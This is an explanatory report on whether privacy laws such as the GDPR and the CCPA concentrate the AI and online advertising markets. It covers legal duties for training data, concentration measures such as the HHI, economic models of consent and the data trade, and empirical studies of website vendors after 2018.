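# Do data protection rules entrench incumbent AI developers, and what would that mean for safety?

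## What do data protection rules require, and how is concentration measured?

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Most of the economic research on its side effects concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020. Both laws aim to restrain companies that hold large amounts of personal data. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the campaign group behind a 2020 amendment to the Californian law, wanted consumers on a "more equal footing" with businesses. Many economists argue that such rules also protect data-rich companies from smaller rivals. If that holds for AI, privacy law helps determine how many firms build the most capable models, which may affect how hard those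 firms race each other and how well governments and outside researchers can supervise them.

### What the GDPR asks of an AI developer

The GDPR bans no use of personal data outright. Martin and von Grafenstein's 2026 review of the economic research, *Innovation and the GDPR*, explains that almost any use can be lawful if the firm meets a set of general conditions, which it must interpret for its own case. The duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A developer that hires a scraping company and tells it what to collect is normally the controller.

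A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) lists six: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Most of these are unusable for text scraped from the web. Consent would mean finding and asking everyone who appears on the scraped pages. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, therefore describe consent as most probably unusable for scraping. A firm with its own users can at least ask them for consent.

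That leaves legitimate interest, which has a three-part test. The firm must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, it must need the personal data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The EDPB gives two examples. A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator without safeguards against misuse fails the test. A company that trains a text model only on freely accessible pages whose subjects clearly made the content public will generally pass if it also respects copyright, limits how much the model memorises, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so details may still change.

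The GDPR is stricter about some data. It prohibits processing information about health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and no large scrape of the web can avoid such material entirely. The EDPB sees partial relief for developers in a 2019 court ruling on search engines. The prohibition would bind a developer only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", but only if the collection is incidental and the developer filters its sources, deletes any such data that the filters miss and stops the model from revealing it.

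Purpose limitation matters most to firms that already hold data. A company that collected photographs to display them to a user's friends cannot assume it may train a model on them. Unless it has consent or a specific law to rely on, it must assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. EU law lists factors to weigh, including the link between the two purposes, the firm's relationship with the people concerned, the sensitivity of the data and the likely consequences. Scientific research and statistics get more favourable treatment.

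Data minimisation allows a firm to process only the personal data it needs, but does not cap the size of a training set. The EDPB reads it as requiring developers to define what data they want before collecting it, skip sites that by their nature contain sensitive data or that disallow scraping, and filter out items with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers.

The regulation also gives people rights against the controller (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016, Articles 12 to 22). They may ask a firm whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy. They may also object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the firm must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A successful objection is one of several grounds for having the data erased. The firm has a month to respond to a request, or three in complex cases, and normally cannot charge a fee.

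Erasure is hard to apply to AI models because a person's details may remain in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, even after the developer removes them from the training dataset. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that regulators must judge case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data. The EDPB conceded in its 2026 draft that current techniques cannot easily delete such data from a finished model. Developers usually filter the model's output instead.

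A controller must also tell people that it is using their data, although a public notice can suffice where contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB would accept such a notice for twenty years of forum posts without direct identifiers, but not for a closed group of 5,000 members whose email addresses the developer has. The controller must keep records of its processing, assess high-risk projects before they begin and report most data breaches within 72 hours. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff from the record-keeping duty, but not if their processing is more than occasional, so a start-up whose business is training models on personal data would rarely qualify.

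The European Union set a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights. The maximum for lapses in duties such as record-keeping is half that, €10 million or 2%. The higher maximum stays at €20 million for firms with turnover up to €500 million, then rises with turnover. For a company with €10 million in sales, €20 million is twice its annual turnover. But regulators must keep each fine proportionate, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a small firm would actually pay.

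### How California's law differs

Under the CCPA, by contrast, a business may collect and use personal information without first establishing a legal basis, as long as it tells people what it is doing. Consumers may tell it to stop selling their information or sharing it for targeted advertising. According to the California Attorney General's guidance page, *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, the business must comply within 15 business days and wait at least a year before asking the consumer to opt back in. A business needs permission in advance to sell data about children under 16. Californians can also ask to see, correct or delete what a business holds on them.

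The opt-out mainly restricts trade in data between firms. A company that collects data from its own customers can keep using it in-house after they opt out of sales, but other companies can no longer buy it. The *California Consumer Privacy Act* also restricts new uses of data less than European law does, requiring a business to give notice if it wants to use data for an incompatible purpose.

The CCPA differs from the GDPR in other ways that matter for AI. According to the California Attorney General, personal information under the CCPA excludes material that people or widely distributed media have lawfully made available to the general public, so much of what a web scraper collects falls outside the law. The GDPR has no such general exclusion. The CCPA also exempts many small firms, because it covers only for-profit businesses that have annual revenue above $25 million (a threshold since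 raised for inflation), that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or that earn at least half of their revenue from selling such data. Penalties are set per violation, regardless of the firm's turnover. In 2024 they were up to $2,500, or $7,500 if the violation was wilful, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The total can still be large in a case that involves many consumers.

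### Where personal data enters a model

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content of any new general-purpose model they place on the EU market, using a template from the European Commission. For older models the deadline is August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the main categories that developers must report: public datasets, private datasets, data scraped from online sources, user data and synthetic data, which other AI models generate. Any of these can contain personal data, and the legal position depends largely on who collected it. The EDPB calls data "first-party" if the controller collected it from the people concerned, and "third-party" if it came from elsewhere, such as a data broker or a scraper.

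Developers use scraped web text in bulk for pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns the general patterns of language. This text includes names, biographies, forum posts and contact details. Licensed data, which developers buy from publishers, forums or brokers, can enter at the same stage or later. It is also third-party data, and the supplier's legal basis does not carry over to the developer. According to the EDPB, a developer that trains on a dataset someone else scraped is responsible for its own use of it.

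Only firms that run other services can draw on first-party data from them. A company with a social network, a search engine or an email product holds years of posts, queries and messages, and the legal question is whether it may use them for a new purpose. User chats come last, because a developer can collect them only once it has an assistant on the market. It can then use the conversations to fine-tune the current model (adjust it with further training) or to train the next one. The law firm Shoosmiths lists data from "provider services and interactions" among what the EU summary must cover. Chats are mostly first-party data, though a user who describes a colleague's illness supplies data about someone who has no dealings with the developer.

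These routes separate two kinds of incumbent. Google and Meta are platforms that had gathered data on their users for years before chatbots existed. OpenAI and Anthropic are newer incumbents that lead in building models. They began without a large consumer service and relied on outside data, and the user data they hold now comes mostly from their own AI products. Google belongs in both groups. A rule that makes third-party data harder to get could strengthen a platform against a model developer, or strengthen both against a newcomer that has neither years of user data nor a popular assistant. Most of the evidence on the GDPR comes from websites, advertising and apps, where the large firms are platforms, so it does not necessarily apply to companies like OpenAI.

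### Measuring concentration and entry

A firm's market share is its percentage of the total activity in a market. Researchers may measure activity by revenue, users, or the number of websites that install a firm's software, and the resulting shares can differ widely. To measure concentration across a whole market, economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of all firms' squared market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

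Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market. The smallest then closes, and all its customers go to the largest.

| Firm | Share before | Squared | Share after | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 | 50 | 2,500 |
| B | 30 | 900 | 30 | 900 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| D | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| HHI | | 3,000 | | 3,800 |

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 before the exit and 2.6 after it. The increase in the HHI depends on where the departing firm's customers go. If they had spread across the three remaining firms in proportion to size, the HHI would have risen only to about 3,580.

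The HHI depends on how the researcher defines the market. A firm can dominate chatbots and still have a small share of the software market as a whole. The HHI also misses companies that were never founded, so researchers look at entry, the arrival of new firms or products over a period. They measure it by counting, for example, start-ups, funding rounds or new apps. Dozens of new firms with hardly any customers would increase entry but leave the HHI almost unchanged.

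### Separating the law's effect from everything else

A change in concentration after May 2018 could have causes other than the GDPR. Most of the studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the law affected with the change in a similar group it did not affect.

Suppose investors fund 100 start-ups in Europe and 200 in the United States in the year before a European privacy law takes effect, then 90 and 220 in the year after. If a researcher assumes that Europe would otherwise have gained 20 start-ups, as the United States did, the estimated effect of the law is a loss of 30. If the researcher instead assumes that Europe would have grown by 10%, the same rate as the United States, it would have reached 110, and the estimated loss is 20.

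Either way, the estimate rests on the assumption that Europe would have followed the American trend without the law. Researchers test this by checking whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. The method's main weakness is that this check cannot rule out something else that changed in one group at the same time as the law. If the United States had introduced a tax break for start-up investors that year, and all 20 extra American deals came from it, the law would have reduced European deals by only 10.

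Martin and von Grafenstein raise this objection to a cloud computing study that found that by 2020 the European customers of one global provider were storing 26% less data than its American customers, relative to the trend before the GDPR. But American investment in AI, which needs a lot of cloud computing, more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while European investment stagnated or fell. The AI boom could account for much of the gap. The 26% is also a relative figure, as difference-in-differences results always are. European demand for cloud services still roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2022.

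Spillovers can bias the result in the other direction. Some American companies apply European standards to their customers at home for convenience, so the law partly affects the comparison group and the method understates its effect.

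## Why would a privacy law favour large firms, and when would it not?

*Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) argues that privacy law can favour large firms because having to ask people for consent burdens small firms more. This challenges the expectation that, since large firms owe part of their advantage to data, restricting it might help their smaller rivals. Other economists point to general compliance costs, the trade in data and the way businesses choose suppliers. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and parts of privacy law work against large firms.

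### Fixed costs and fines

Some compliance costs are about the same however many users a firm has. Martin and von Grafenstein explain that a firm under the GDPR usually needs software that tracks where personal data goes, ties it to a legal basis and a purpose, and lets the firm act on people's requests. Other costs, such as staff time spent on those requests, grow with the number of users.

Suppose complying with the law costs a firm €200,000 a year plus €0.05 per user, and each user brings in €10. A start-up with 200,000 users turns over €2 million and pays €210,000, or 10.5% of its turnover. A platform with 200 million users turns over €2 billion and pays €10.2 million, or about 0.5%. If both firms would otherwise earn a profit of 8% of turnover, the law pushes the start-up into a loss and costs the platform about a sixteenth of its profit.

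In practice, compliance costs rise with a firm's size. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) cites industry estimates of $1.1 billion for Britain's FTSE 350 companies and $7.8 billion for America's Fortune 500. That is roughly $3 million and $16 million per company, far more than a start-up could spend. Large firms therefore gain an advantage only if their compliance costs grow more slowly than their turnover.

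Legal uncertainty adds to the burden because courts take years to settle what a new law means, and a large firm can more easily pay for advice in the meantime. The GDPR provides for codes of conduct and certificates that would reduce the uncertainty, and it requires regulators to consider the needs of small firms in setting these up. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the authorities made the procedures so complex that firms have hardly used them.

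The GDPR also raised the maximum fine for everyone. Peukert and colleagues report that the maximum under the earlier national laws was typically between €12,000 and €600,000. Under the GDPR, it is ten times annual turnover for the start-up in the example, 20% for a firm with a turnover of €100 million, and 4% for the platform. The start-up would not pay that much, but the figure could still make its founders or investors more cautious.

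### Consent and breadth

A rule that makes firms ask for consent can favour a firm with many services, because one agreement covers all of them. Campbell and colleagues show this with a model of two websites. A generalist covers every topic that interests a consumer. A specialist that has not yet entered the market could cover some of those topics better. An earlier draft with the full workings, Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), relies on these quantities:

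- *s* is the share of the consumer's interests that the specialist covers.
- *H* is the quality of the specialist's content, and *L* is the lower quality of the generalist's.
- *T* is the revenue from serving all of a consumer's interests with advertising based on personal data, and *U* is the lower revenue without such data. A website that serves only some of the interests earns that fraction of *T* or *U*.
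- *F* is the specialist's cost of entering the market.
- *d* is the effort it costs the consumer to give one firm consent.

The specialist first decides whether to enter. Both firms then decide whether to use personal data, and finally the consumer chooses which sites to visit.

Without a consent rule, both firms use personal data and the consumer visits both. The specialist earns *s* × *T* and enters if that is more than *F*.

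With the rule, the consumer visits a site that asks for consent only if the site adds more than *d*. The specialist adds *s* × (*H* − *L*), because the generalist already covers the same topics less well. The generalist adds (1 − *s*) × *L*, because nobody else covers the remaining topics. A specialist that adds less than *d* has to do without personal data and earns only *s* × *U*. The rule therefore keeps out any specialist for which

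*s* × (*H* − *L*) < *d* and *s* × *U* < *F* < *s* × *T*.

Suppose a specialist serves 20% of a consumer's interests at a quality of 14, while a generalist serves all of them at a quality of 10. Serving all of a consumer's interests earns €10 with targeted advertising or €6 with untargeted advertising, and entry costs €1.50 per consumer. Without a consent rule, the specialist would earn €2 from targeted advertising and enter. Under the rule, targeting requires consent, which reduces the consumer's benefit by 1. The specialist adds only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the consumer would refuse. Untargeted advertising would earn the specialist €1.20, which is less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. The generalist can easily get consent and now earns €10 instead of the €8 it would have earned alongside the specialist. A specialist with a quality of 16 would add 1.2, get consent and enter despite the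 rule.

The generalist wins here because of its breadth, but a strong enough specialist can reverse the result. If the specialist covers 60% of the consumer's interests at a quality of 20, it adds 6 and the generalist adds 4. If consent costs 5, only the specialist can use personal data. A newcomer with one very popular product could therefore do better under a consent rule than an old firm with a range of mediocre ones.

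Campbell and colleagues assume that consent takes the same effort at every firm. If people are more willing to trust well-known companies, small firms do worse than the model predicts. The draft also assumes that people do not mind firms using their data, but in the published version they do, and without a privacy law the most worried consumers use neither site. The consent rule can still keep specialists out, even when several serve different niches.

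The rule keeps out fewer specialists, though still some, when firms charge their customers, because they can offer a discount to make up for the trouble of giving consent. Free websites can't do this. Regulators could also reduce *d* with a standard consent form, or let people decide once for all firms. In the model, a single decision would remove the specialist's disadvantage entirely, but only if firms could not keep asking users for individual exceptions.

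For AI developers, the argument applies to data from their own users, such as chats. It applies much less to scraped text, because asking everyone for consent is impractical.

### Limits on the trade in data

Privacy laws, such as California's opt-out, tend to restrict data transfers between firms more than reuse within one. Under the GDPR, a consent notice must list every outside company that will process the data (Johnson and Shriver, 2020, *Privacy & market concentration*), so a firm that does its own analysis and advertising has fewer companies to list.

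Such limits are wasteful because many firms can use the same data at once, a property that economists call nonrivalry. Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, give the example of Tesla, which trains self-driving software on recordings from its customers' cars. If the customers owned the recordings, they could also sell them to Waymo and other competitors, and Tesla could still use them. New firms could then develop self-driving cars more easily.

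Tesla has little reason to sell the recordings itself, since they would help a rival to replace it. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, build this fear into a model in which firms become more productive the more data they use, whether their own or other firms'. They simulate the same economy under different rules:

| Rule | Share of a firm's data that others use | Staff per firm | Firms per million workers | Incumbents replaced each year | Consumption relative to the optimum |
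|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers own data | 49% | 848 | 955 | 4.8% | 99% |
| Firms own data | 13% | 953 | 867 | 0.3% | 90% |
| Firms own data but may not sell it | 0% | 987 | 843 | 0% | 49% |

Jones and Tonetti liken the ban on sales to an opt-out law such as California's. Consumers lose privacy when a firm sells their data but get none of the proceeds, so they have every reason to opt out. In the simulation, the ban makes firms about 4% larger and reduces their number by about 3%. Moving from consumer to firm ownership of data has a bigger effect on both firm size and the number of firms. Firms then keep most data to themselves without any law requiring it, which leaves fewer sales for a privacy law to stop.

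The ban reduces consumption far more, by almost half. Jones and Tonetti warn that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for the American economy. All the firms in the model are also the same size, so it cannot show a data-rich incumbent pulling ahead of an entrant. It does suggest a reason for mergers, because firms that cannot buy each other's data can still pool it by merging, as far as the law lets the merged company combine it.

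How much an incumbent gains from exclusive data depends on how much the data improves its product. Using Google and Facebook image-recognition experiments published in 2015 and 2017, Jones and Tonetti calculate that doubling the number of training images reduces errors by about 6% on average. At that rate, a firm with ten times as many images as its rival would make about 17% fewer errors. That difference could decide which firm wins a market where all customers want the most accurate product, but it might matter little where customers care more about price or design.

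### Business customers and legal risk

A privacy law can also change which suppliers businesses choose. Johnson and Shriver suggest that a company may prefer a large supplier because it expects that supplier to comply better, reducing the company's own legal risk.

The GDPR creates such a risk for websites. According to Peukert and colleagues, a website that embeds another company's tool can share responsibility for what happens to its visitors' data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that this applied to a website with a Facebook "Like" button, but only for the steps that it and Facebook had determined together. The website must obtain consent, and visitors can sue it for damages if the supplier breaks the rules within that shared responsibility. The shared liability does not cover regulators' fines.

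A website owner can rarely inspect a supplier's systems, so they may treat a famous name as a rough sign of good compliance. Small suppliers would be at less of a disadvantage if they could certify their compliance, but few firms have used the GDPR's certification procedures. The law also gives customers a reason to avoid some large suppliers. A website owner must arrange extra safeguards if a supplier is in a non-EU country whose data protection the European Commission has not approved. This should help European suppliers of any size. A bank or hospital buying an AI system to handle personal data faces a similar choice.

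### What could help smaller firms

The GDPR gives people a right to data portability, which lets them take their data from one service to another. In principle this brings European law a little closer to the consumer ownership that Jones and Tonetti favour, since a user could give the same records to a second firm. It could make switching easier, because a new music service, for example, could import a listener's history and make good recommendations from the first day. Portability helps less with training a model, because that takes data from many people, and each of them would have to transfer their own.

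Limits on combining data across services would weaken the generalist in the consent model. In the example above, the generalist needs one agreement for everything it offers. If the law instead required a separate agreement for each of 20 equally large services, each service would be worth 0.5 to the consumer. That is less than the cost of consent, so the generalist would have to run them without personal data. Purpose limitation already has some of this effect, because it can stop a company from using data from one service to improve another. How much it helps entrants depends on how strictly regulators apply it.

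Enforcement may also fall mainly on large firms. A firm's incentive to comply depends on the size of a possible fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose regulators fine one in five platforms but only one in 2,000 start-ups each year, and that each fine is 1% of turnover. The platform from the first example would pay an average of €4 million a year, and the start-up €10. Some start-ups would then ignore much of the law and avoid the fixed costs of complying. Start-ups that sell to businesses would gain less from this, because their customers may refuse to work with a supplier that does not comply.

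A privacy law could make people more willing to try a company they have never heard of. Martin and von Grafenstein list this among the ways the GDPR might help innovation. A new firm benefits more from a legal guarantee than an established one, which can rely on its reputation. The guarantee helps only if people know about it and believe regulators will enforce it. Otherwise, a consent request may only remind them that they do not know the firm.

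*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) offers a different argument for limits on data. When one person shares data with a platform, the platform also learns about similar people. Suppose a platform would pay 1 for information about each of two people who are almost identical. The first values privacy at only 0.5 and sells. The platform can now predict nearly everything about the second person, who has little privacy left to protect. That person will therefore sell for almost nothing, however much they valued privacy before. Once the second person sells, the first also has little privacy left to protect, so the platform can get both people's data for almost nothing.

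Acemoglu and colleagues derive the price for less extreme cases. If both people value privacy at *v* and the correlation between their characteristics is *ρ*, each receives

*v* × (2 − *ρ*²)² / (2 × (4 − *ρ*²)).

With no correlation, the platform pays each person 0.5*v*. With a correlation of 0.9, it pays each about 0.22*v*, so it pays less for both people's data than it would have paid for one person's alone. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the price of a person's data never rises, and may fall, as more people share theirs.

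This gives a platform with many users a cost advantage over a new one, even without a privacy law. Limits on data collection might reduce that advantage, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not show that such limits help entrants. When they add a second platform to their model, the two compete on equal terms, and competition can leave society worse off by splitting up users who benefit from being on the same platform.

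The models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Jones and Tonetti lead to nearly opposite views of a ban on data sales. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a ban improves welfare if enough people value their privacy highly and others' data reveals a lot about them. Jones and Tonetti find that a ban greatly reduces welfare, even though they assume that sharing all of a person's data with every firm would do as much harm as a 10% cut in consumption. Part of the difference is that Acemoglu and colleagues study what people sell to a platform, while Jones and Tonetti study what firms sell to each other, and a law could restrict one kind of sale much more than the other.

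Funding does not obviously explain the researchers' conclusions. Google and Microsoft supported the research by Acemoglu and colleagues, which is critical of data markets. Tucker, who co-wrote the consent model, has received grants from Google for other work, according to a disclosure in Marthews and Tucker (2019), *Privacy policy and competition*.

### What to look for in the evidence

If the largest firm's market share rises after a privacy law, the cause could be fixed costs, consent, cautious business customers or some combination of these. Comparing websites that ask visitors for consent with websites that don't can help separate the effect of consent from that of cautious customers. Concentration should rise mainly on the websites that ask if consent is the cause, but on both kinds if businesses are switching to suppliers they consider safer.

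California's privacy law, the CCPA, offers a better test of limits on the data trade. It exempts many small firms, which therefore avoid its fixed costs, and it mainly restricts data sales. If firms that collect their own data gained ground on firms that buy it, that would suggest the limits on sales were the cause. The economists Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet build this distinction between firms into a model and test it on AI firms.

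| Explanation | What should happen after the law |
|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Small firms lose more profit than large ones in the same industry, and fewer new firms enter, whether or not they ask for consent or buy data. |
| Consent | Firms with a narrow range of services lose data or users to broader ones, especially where the service is free. |
| Limits on the data trade | Firms that buy data lose ground to firms that collect their own, even among firms of equal size. |
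| Cautious business customers | Businesses drop small suppliers first, mainly for services that handle personal data. |
| Portability | Users move their data to new services, and services that can import it grow faster. |
| Limits on combining data | Companies with many services lose some of their lead over companies with one. |
| Enforcement against large firms | Large firms cut back their use of data more than small ones, particularly after major fines. |
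| Trust | Little-known firms gain users faster than famous ones. |
| Less information about similar people | As fewer people share data, platforms have to offer more in return for it. |

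## Did the GDPR concentrate web technology and online advertising?

Much of the evidence on privacy law and concentration comes from websites, because outsiders can see which other companies' tools a website uses. A typical page contains tools from these companies, called vendors, that place advertisements, count visitors, host videos or supply "Like" buttons. When someone opens the page, their browser contacts each vendor's servers and often sends a cookie or another identifier that counts as personal data under the GDPR. Software can record these contacts, so economists could observe websites dropping vendors as the law took effect.

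### The first week

The most closely timed study is Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They started with the 2,000 most popular websites in each of the 28 EU countries, the United States and Canada, plus the 2,000 most popular worldwide. After removing duplicates, they had 27,303 sites that their software could load. They used it to try each homepage 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, with the visits set to look as if they came from France. Only the first scan came before 25 May, when the GDPR began to apply.

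The average site used 14.5 vendors before the GDPR took effect and about 15% fewer a week later. Three quarters of the drop occurred between the first scan, on 23 and 24 May, and the second, which began on 25 May. Such a sudden drop is hard to explain by anything other than the law. Advertising vendors lost the largest share of their links to websites, 24%, and privacy compliance tools were the only category that grew.

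Johnson and Shriver define a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors. By this measure, the HHI rose 17%, from 146 to 171. The HHI would have stayed the same if every vendor had lost the same proportion of its customers, so the largest vendors must have lost a smaller proportion.

An HHI of 171 is still very low. It corresponds to about 58 vendors of equal size, down from 69, while the American merger guidelines of the time called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500. But the low level partly reflects how the researchers drew the market. The total combines advertising networks, web hosts and visitor counters, although a website can't replace one with another. Within some of these categories, the HHI was far higher:

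| Type of vendor | HHI before the GDPR | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The total also counts each Google product as a separate vendor. Together, these products accounted for 28.8% of all links before the GDPR and 31.9% a week later. If Google were counted as one firm, the square of its share alone would contribute about 830 points to the HHI before the deadline and 1,020 after it. The market was therefore much more concentrated than an HHI of 146 would indicate, and the change in points was also much larger.

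Another reason advertising has a low HHI is that websites often use several advertising vendors at once, which keeps down each vendor's share. Google's advertising platform was on 62.8% of the websites but had only 14.5% of the advertising links. When Johnson and Shriver instead weighted each website equally and split that weight evenly among its advertising vendors, the HHI for advertising was 2,371 before the GDPR and 2,717 a week later. The level depends heavily on the method, but advertising became more concentrated under both.

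### Why websites kept the largest vendors

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Without them, the HHI fell from 46.0 to 43.2. Both companies lost customers but gained market share because their competitors lost even more. The proportion of websites using Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, and Facebook's reach fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. When a website that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

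The leading vendor did not always win. Taboola led in native advertising, which imitates the content around it, but websites that chose between Taboola and a rival kept Taboola only 22% of the time, and the category became less concentrated. The market was tiny, though, with just 23 such choices.

Consent does not seem to explain the shift. Johnson and Shriver found that the HHI rose by 25 points both on websites with a consent or cookie-notice tool and on those without one. This is a weak test of the theory that people consent more readily to large firms, because visitors had little chance to choose between vendors. Most websites that asked for consent hid or left out the list of vendors, and many contacted vendors before the visitor had agreed to anything.

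Legal risk fits the results better. The HHI rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by less than 6% among the rest. Websites with a small share of European visitors also cut more vendors than those with a large share. Johnson and Shriver suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. A website with 5% of its visitors in Europe risks as large a fine as one of the same size with 95%, but has far less European business to protect.

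A cautious website owner might keep Google because they expect it to comply better than other vendors, or because they assume regulators would pursue Google before its customers. Owners might also keep Google because its product is better. Johnson and Shriver did not observe prices or quality, so they cannot separate these explanations.

### A second study finds a smaller change

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive built by loading the homepages of about half a million sites roughly twice a month. With a year of data from before the GDPR, they could estimate the existing trend and look for a sudden break from it.

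Websites of European firms with European audiences immediately cut the number of outside domains they contacted by 7.6%. Even websites with no legal duty to comply, because both the firm and its audience were outside the EU, cut theirs by 2.2%. Less popular websites made most of the cuts.

Counting all of a company's products as one firm, Peukert and colleagues found that the HHI rose by 16 points (1.7%) from 951. Google's market share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. When they left Google out, they found no clear change in concentration. The two studies therefore have similar findings on the direction of the effect and Google's role in it, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

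Part of the gap probably comes from which visitors and websites the researchers measured. The archive's servers are in California, so websites treated them as American visitors. Johnson and Shriver found that, three months after the GDPR, websites used an average of 1.37 more vendors for an American visitor than for a French one. The 2022 study also measures concentration worldwide. In their 2020 working paper, Peukert and colleagues separated websites by audience and found that the HHI rose by about 3% among websites aimed at Europeans, where Google gained 0.5 percentage points, and did not change significantly elsewhere.

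Google gained mainly in services that depend on personal data. Its share of analytics, which tracks how visitors use a website, rose by 1.4 percentage points from 39.4%, and its share of advertising rose by 0.4 points from 27.1%. Its share fell by 1.1 points from 75.8% in video and audio players, and by 0.4 points from 70.6% in services that deliver content and code. Concern about legal risk could produce this pattern, but a general preference for large suppliers would not.

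Large vendors could also lose market share. According to the 2020 working paper, Facebook's share of the market for "Like", "Share" and login buttons fell by 9.8% on European websites. Peukert and colleagues link this to Facebook's poor reputation on privacy and to court cases that made websites share responsibility for such buttons. They also found a small shift towards vendors with European web addresses, whose share of requests from European websites rose by 0.34 percentage points. The extra safeguards for sending data outside the EU should encourage such a shift.

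Both studies count websites, not revenue. As a rough check, Peukert and colleagues used a handful of quarterly figures to compare the companies' advertising revenue before and after the law. They found no significant change for Google and a fall for Facebook of about 14% in Europe and 12% elsewhere. Since Facebook's revenue fell almost as much outside Europe, the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, may explain more of the fall than the GDPR does. Still, there is no sign in these figures that Google's larger market share increased its revenue.

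### Did the change last?

By December 2018, the number of vendors per website and the overall HHI had returned almost exactly to their earlier levels. But websites still used 6.3% fewer advertising vendors than before the GDPR, and the HHI for advertising vendors was still 6.3% higher.

Johnson and Shriver calculate that websites restored only about a third of the vendor links they had cut in the first week. Most of the recovery in vendor use came from new links to vendors already on the market. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, and continued growth at that rate would account for about a fifth of the recovery. The spread of consent tools accounts for less than 2%.

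Johnson and Shriver suspect that weak enforcement also contributed. European regulators criticised the industry but did not fine websites for their use of cookies until December 2020, when the French data protection authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Before then, websites may have concluded that they could safely add vendors again. Regulators paid most attention to advertising, which could be why the effect lasted longer there.

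The recovery does not prove that the law's effect disappeared. Without the GDPR, vendor numbers might have kept growing and been even higher by December. Johnson and Shriver could not estimate this by difference-in-differences because websites outside Europe changed their behaviour too, so they trust the first-week figures more than the later ones.

Peukert and colleagues found that the number of outside domains a website contacted fell in May 2018 but soon resumed its upward trend. The number that set cookies also fell, but it stayed lower on websites the GDPR covered, which suggests a more lasting change.

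Johnson and Shriver also have later data, from January 2020 to June 2021, which cover two events that made websites review their vendors. The first was a new version of the advertising industry's standard for recording consent, which many websites adopted between August and October 2020. Vendor use fell by 7% over that period, and the HHI rose by 24 points from 162. The second was a deadline of 1 April 2021, when the French authority was due to start enforcing its cookie rules. The HHI rose by 11 points from 179 in the four weeks around the deadline, nearly all of it in one week.

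That left the HHI at about 190, above its 2018 peak of 171. The law's effect on concentration may therefore have only temporarily faded, returning whenever websites expected enforcement. But vendor use was also falling between the two events, for reasons that Johnson and Shriver do not identify, so not all of the rise since 2018 can be attributed to the GDPR.

### The value of the data that remains

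When a firm loses some of its data, the rest may become more useful. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied an intermediary that collects data across much of the online travel industry. In an earlier draft, *The Economic Consequences of Data Privacy Regulation* (2020), they describe their method as difference-in-differences, based on where the GDPR applied.

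They found that the GDPR's consent requirement reduced the number of consumers the intermediary could observe by 12.5%. It could track the remaining consumers for longer. MLex's *Columbia, MIT economists find GDPR makes some consumers easier to track online* (2020) reports that cookies lasted 8% longer. The remaining consumers were also worth more to advertisers on average, which offset part of the loss. To offset all of it, their average value would have had to rise by about 14%.

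Aridor and colleagues conclude that people who care about privacy make everyone else more predictable when they opt out. This can happen if those people used to protect themselves by deleting cookies. Suppose 100 people each visit a travel site four times. Ninety keep their cookies, and ten delete them after every visit. The intermediary sees 130 apparent customers, 40 of whom never return. If the ten opt out instead, it sees 90 customers, each with a complete history. It loses a tenth of the visits but can predict much better what a typical customer will do.

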